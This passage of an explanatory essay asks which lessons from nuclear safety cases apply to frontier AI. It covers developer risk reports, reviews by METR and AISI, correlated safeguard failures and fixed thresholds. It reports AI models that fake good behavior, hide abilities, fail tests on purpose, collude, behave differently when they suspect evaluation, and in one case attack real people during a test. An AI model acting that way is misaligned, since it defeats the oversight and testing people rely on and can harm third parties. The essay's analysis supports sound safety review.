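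Bye thinks full autonomy might be acceptable where the worst case is mild or nobody lives nearby, such as underground at a remote site or on the moon, but that ordinary industrial plants will probably still need human oversight. For a microreactor, much would depend on whether its owner could make Purdue's argument that the reactor survives the worst thing the controller can do. If so, the owner could remove operators without relying on the model for safety. Otherwise, the model would take over part of the operators' safety job, and the owner would have to show how reliably it does that.

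## Which nuclear lessons apply to safety cases for frontier AI?

Unlike the owner of a small reactor, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) can seldom argue that the worst a model could do would be harmless. People use these models for almost anything, including writing software that runs elsewhere. Developers' safety cases therefore depend much more on evidence about the model itself, which nuclear regulators have found the hardest kind to judge.

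### Who writes the cases and who reviews them

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases first formally appeared in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In a safety case for frontier AI, a developer argues that a particular model, used with particular safeguards, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Companies publish much of this argument in risk reports.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, has the structure of a safety case. Its part on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Claim 7 is that Anthropic's analysis of the possible threats is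 sufficient.

Outside review is recent. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a pilot review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025 and has reviewed several reports since. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organization inside a government department, also tests models, some of them before release. It had been doing this for two years by December 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Unlike a nuclear regulator, neither METR nor AISI can refuse a license.

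### Eight steps, most of them hard

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on safety cases for decades, divide ordinary safety engineering into eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Step | High-pressure reactor trip | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the surroundings | The reactor, its pipes and its sensors | Wherever users put it |
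| 2. State the job | Trip before the pressure gets too high | Help with almost any request |
| 3. Find the hazards | Turbine stop, stuck valve, failed sensor | Open-ended, including misuse |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Trip at 2,385 psig despite any single failure | Rules on harmful behavior, usually without a failure rate |
| 5. Check that the requirements cover the hazards | Accident analysis | Expert judgment and example scenarios |
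| 6. Specify how the system works | Bistables and a two-out-of-four vote | No specification of the learned behavior |
| 7. Verify the result | Compare the equipment with its specification | Tests, including attempts to provoke bad behavior |
| 8. Write the safety case | Safety analysis report | Risk report |

Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 hard in any system, because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. A general-purpose model makes steps 1 to 5 hard too, since its developer doesn't know where people will use it.

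Much of the public evidence about frontier models comes from tests, which belong to step 7. Aviation accidents suggest that this is the wrong place to concentrate. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure at step 7. They trace the accidents to step 5, including the 737 MAX crashes, where the requirements did not deal with a single sensor failure. Research on nuclear plant events also found that errors in requirements contributed most to those events. A frontier developer would therefore do well to have outsiders attack its list of hazards as hard as they attack the model.

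In 2024 they found no mention of diverse safeguards or defense-in-depth in any company or national framework they examined, but that criticism is now dated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites both Google DeepMind and OpenAI as invoking defense-in-depth, and Anthropic's August report covers monitoring, sandboxes and filters that block a model's actions.

### Scrutiny in proportion to the harm

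Nuclear regulators examine an emergency cooling pump much more closely than a pump that drains a sump. Bloomfield and Rushby would apply the same principle to AI. They add that critical systems need different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with everyday methods.

Grading by safety class is harder to apply to a frontier model than to a pump, which has one function. The same model might help a student with an essay in one session and search a company's network for weaknesses in another. If a reviewer must assign it a single class, the only safe choice is the class for its most dangerous use. Every capable model would then face the strictest requirements, and the grading would serve no purpose.

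Reviewers can avoid this by grading each use of a model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that the field has drifted from "safe use of AI" toward "safe AI" and should return to the former. A developer decides what a model may read, change and run. A model that drafts text for a person to check would need a modest safety case, and one that can change the code used to train its successor would need a demanding one. Anthropic already makes separate arguments about internal and external use, and about reversible and irreversible harm. Grading by use fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, because the developer then controls none of the uses.

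Grading by use also has to account for how much a system is used. A chatbot that does serious harm in one conversation in ten million would do so ten times a day if it had 100 million conversations a day, even though it sounds like a low-consequence product.

### Safeguards that may fail together

Nuclear regulators give little credit for using several safeguards if a single cause could defeat them all, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) caps the combined claim for a group of lesser safeguards. Frontier AI developers also layer safeguards, so their safety cases raise the same question of whether one cause could defeat several at once.

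Dung and Mai calculate that ten safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they always coincided. Even if only 1% of each safeguard's failures came from a cause common to all ten, they would fail together about once in 1,000 times.

They then considered which conditions would defeat each of seven alignment techniques, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developers intend. Five of the techniques are:

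- human feedback, in which people's ratings steer the training
- AI feedback, in which another model does the rating according to written rules
- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
- debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge
- representation engineering, in which researchers find and adjust the internal patterns linked to ideas such as honesty

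| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Holds |
| The model learns early to fake good behavior | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Holds | Vulnerable |
| AI systems collude | Holds | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Holds |
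| Narrow training on bad examples causes broad bad behavior | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Holds |
| Judging work is as hard as doing it | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Holds |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |

The first three techniques require few extra resources and fit the usual way of training models, but they can fail under nearly the same conditions. Debate and representation engineering together would cover every condition in the table except the last, but Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model whose developers had used debate. Two further techniques share fewer weaknesses but reduce performance more. Dung and Mai think private companies are unlikely to accept that loss because they fear falling behind.

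A developer could fairly reply that two methods with a shared weakness need not fail together. Both might be vulnerable to a deceptive model and still catch different deceptions. The table's entries are also reasoned judgments that Dung and Mai call exploratory, and the table omits monitoring and testing, which probably fail for other reasons.

But these points justify adding safeguards more than they justify claiming credit for them. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable, but think it very difficult to show by how much. The British ceiling fits that position well because it allows some credit for a group of safeguards but limits the total, however many are added.

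A reviewer could apply the idea to Anthropic's Claim 3. Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" rating with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and its assessment of their behavior. It rates the problem "unlikely" on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Together they support the stronger rating only if they are not all wrong for the same reason. If models behaved well only when researchers were watching, both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones would make the problem seem less likely than it is.

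### Ceilings on claimed probabilities

Anthropic rates its claims in words, which readers can interpret as very different probabilities. Claim 6 is that catastrophic harm from unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader who takes "very unlikely" as a 1% chance that the model is badly misaligned, and "somewhat likely" as a 70% chance of mitigation, would put the chance of unmitigated misalignment at 0.3%. A reader who takes them as 10% and 55% would get 4.5%, fifteen times as much.

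Developers have good reason to avoid numbers because, like nuclear regulators, they have no method for calculating them. A figure such as 0.3% would look like a measurement, and a government might use it as one in its planning.

However, a reviewer can limit the reliability a developer claims for a system without estimating its actual reliability. A reviewer of frontier AI could borrow ONR's limit for software that lacks a robust justification, and credit a monitoring system with stopping at most 70% of harmful actions until the developer had tested it thoroughly. The principle would apply, but the number would be somewhat arbitrary, because ONR's limits reflect experience with conventional software and nobody has a comparable record for AI monitors.

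An argument that an accident is impossible is much stronger than a calculation that it is improbable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil reactor might explode like a nuclear bomb, which it can't do because the core doesn't contain enough fissile material. The equivalent for frontier AI is an argument that a model lacks the ability to do the harm. Developers could rely on this argument for weaker models, but it weakens with each generation and depends on tests that a capable model might fail on purpose. Anthropic accordingly uses only the word "unlikely" in Claim 1, and its stated limitations include that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.

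### Settling the criteria before the review

Sandia's reviewers wanted a published checklist that nuclear applicants could read before applying. Frontier AI companies publish thresholds that are meant to trigger stronger precautions, but each company can change its own thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons since the previous report. The new thresholds may be better, but a nuclear plant would need the regulator's approval to change a limit in its technical specifications.

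The threshold for automated research shows what else a criterion has to specify. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, the company gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator.

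METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, and considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A separate METR study in November estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Someone who wanted a result above or below two could find a reasonable method that produced it. To prevent this, the criterion would have to name the benchmarks, models and calculation before anyone saw the results.

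A well-known drawback of fixed criteria is that companies learn to satisfy the list. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favors nuclear energy as a model for AI, but the lesson it takes from that industry is to reward real engagement with new risks over superficial adherence to set procedures. AI also changes so quickly that a list may omit the most important risk within months.

Criteria for evidence stay useful longer than criteria for results. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had problems with its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. With a published standard for surveys, Anthropic would have known about these problems before it ran one, and the standard would be just as useful for next year's model. It also wouldn't stop the company from investigating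 a risk that nobody had listed.

### Reviewers who can see everything

METR has often seen more than the public. It read an unredacted draft of the 2025 pilot report and an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed in March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

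The November study of Anthropic's research pace was more thorough but gave the public less information. Lorica reports that a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on released and unreleased models, though without unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and describe the important ones.

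Anthropic withheld the details on the grounds that they could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious argument, because if faster progress is dangerous, publishing those details for the sake of safety would be self-defeating. Nuclear vendors also keep trade secrets out of the public versions of their applications.

The NRC sees the full version, including the vendor's secrets, can ask as many questions as it likes, and can refuse the license. METR, by contrast, has to rely on the company's cooperation and can't stop a release. Its influence comes mainly from what it publishes, so redaction reduces that influence much more than it would reduce the NRC's.

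METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second outside team would help most when the evidence is ambiguous. A workable compromise might be to give two or three independent groups confidential access to the full record and publish how far they agree.

*Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model may well find errors that people missed, but it would not count as an independent reviewer in the nuclear sense, because the assessment is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors read companies' internal safety cases as well as their raw test results.

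### No accident list and no trip button

The NRC's analysis of shared faults works because each plant already has a list of accidents to combine them with. Engineers define worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, that cover the milder ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to list enough such events for AI, where harm can arise in many unrelated ways. Anthropic's Claim 7, that its threat analysis is sufficient, therefore has to take the place of an accident list.

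Even a short list would be better than none if developers added to it after each incident and near miss, as aviation and nuclear power do. It would be weakest at the start, when the worst accident might be one that nobody had seen.

A reactor also has an obvious safe condition, with the control rods in and the cooling running. Ending a conversation with a chatbot is usually safe too. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may not be, and switching off a model that thousands of businesses depend on would itself cause harm. Some failures have no safe state, because nobody can take back a leaked secret or a stolen copy of the model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend designing for recovery as well as prevention. An agent, for example, could work on a copy of the records until a person approves the result.

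### Hostile users and frequent releases

Reactor operators are trained and licensed, whereas frontier AI models are used by the public, including some people who want them to fail. A safeguard that an attacker can get past once in 10,000 attempts would look respectable in a nuclear safety case. But an attacker who can automate 10,000 varied attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then share the method. The failure rate per attempt is therefore a poor measure of such a safeguard. Nuclear plants treat sabotage as a security problem and defend against a specified kind of attacker. A frontier safety case could similarly state how much skill, time and money its safeguards should withstand.

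The difference in speed is harder to reconcile. Limerick's review took more than three years. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of July 15. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that this gap of about a month would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. METR published its review 16 weeks after July 15. A week later, commentators were discussing the safety documents of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2.

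Nuclear regulation handles frequent changes with the screening questions in 10 CFR 50.59, which can let a plant make a change without NRC approval. Anthropic took a similar approach in its 2025 pilot report, arguing that the report's conclusions would also apply to future models within a stated scope. The plant rule works because engineers can usually predict what a new valve will do. Retraining can change a model's behavior in ways its developers did not plan, so answering such questions for AI would require test results.

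### A model that suspects a test

Statistical tests that support a claimed failure rate assume that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use. A pressure bistable cannot do otherwise. In AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model does something harmful in one in 1,000 real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, it would have a 5% chance of passing all of 2,995 tests. If it suspected 96% of them, only about 120 could reveal the harmful behavior, and its chance of passing them all would rise to 89%.

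This is the worst case, because a model may consider that it is being tested without being convinced, and might act the same either way. In an Anthropic measure that comes closer to behavior, investigators use tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found such an effect in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. If awareness improved the model's behavior in all of those cases, the harmful model in the example would pass all 2,995 tests 18% of the time.

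Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior, in either direction or size. A reviewer needs that estimate. Suspicion would not be a statistical problem if the model suspected a test in 96% of tests and also in 96% of real tasks, so the developer would have to measure suspicion in real use too, and compare the model's behavior with and without it.

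Suspecting that it is in a test can also make a model more dangerous in the real world. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, the model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

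Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning shows that it believed the situation was simulated. A reviewer should then give full weight to harmful actions, but little weight to their absence until the developer has shown that the model acts the same when it doesn't suspect a test.

A conventional limiter, as used in nuclear plants, applies the same check to every command in testing and in operation, so it can protect against a model that behaves well only in tests. Plants also run new monitors alongside the old method and compare the results in real use. Frontier developers can do this for common, minor failures, but they can't wait for a catastrophe to happen.

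### The case against borrowing

Some of the doubts come from people who know the nuclear industry. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) notes that work on frontier safety cases leaves questions unanswered and that nuclear plants need a level of certainty that traditional safety cases will struggle to provide for AI. No regulator seems to have accepted a neural network for tripping a reactor. Nuclear regulators have mostly relied on conventional equipment to back up machine learning, and no such equipment exists for most uses of a general-purpose model. On this view, AI developers would be adopting an expensive system from people who have not solved the problem either.

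Limerick's upgrade was slow and expensive even though its software had a specification. A frontier developer that went through a comparable review would release a model several generations out of date. Less careful competitors would carry on, and Dung and Mai point out that the incentive to skip safety grows with its cost. Delay can also keep worse technology in service, as it did with analog parts at US plants, and a new AI model may be safer than the one it replaces.

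In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledge that people see traditional assurance as slow, costly, and an obstacle to innovation. They propose making it more rigorous, with a stricter form of argument that engineers develop along with the system and update as it changes. They also want to automate much of the updating, which is plausible but unproven, since they describe some of the tools from their own US-funded project as immature.

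The cost objection is strong against copying nuclear licensing as a whole but weak against most of the separate lessons. A ceiling on claimed probabilities takes almost no effort to write down, and a standard for evidence would take a few pages. METR's 11 weeks are much shorter than Limerick's three years, but they would still take up most of the time between releases if a company released a model every three months. Reviewers would probably have to follow a company's work continuously and examine only what had changed in each model.

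The hard lesson for AI companies to adopt is giving a reviewer the power to delay a release. Every delay could shrink a company's lead, whereas much of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Governments do not let reactor owners make the equivalent decision alone, for much the same reason.
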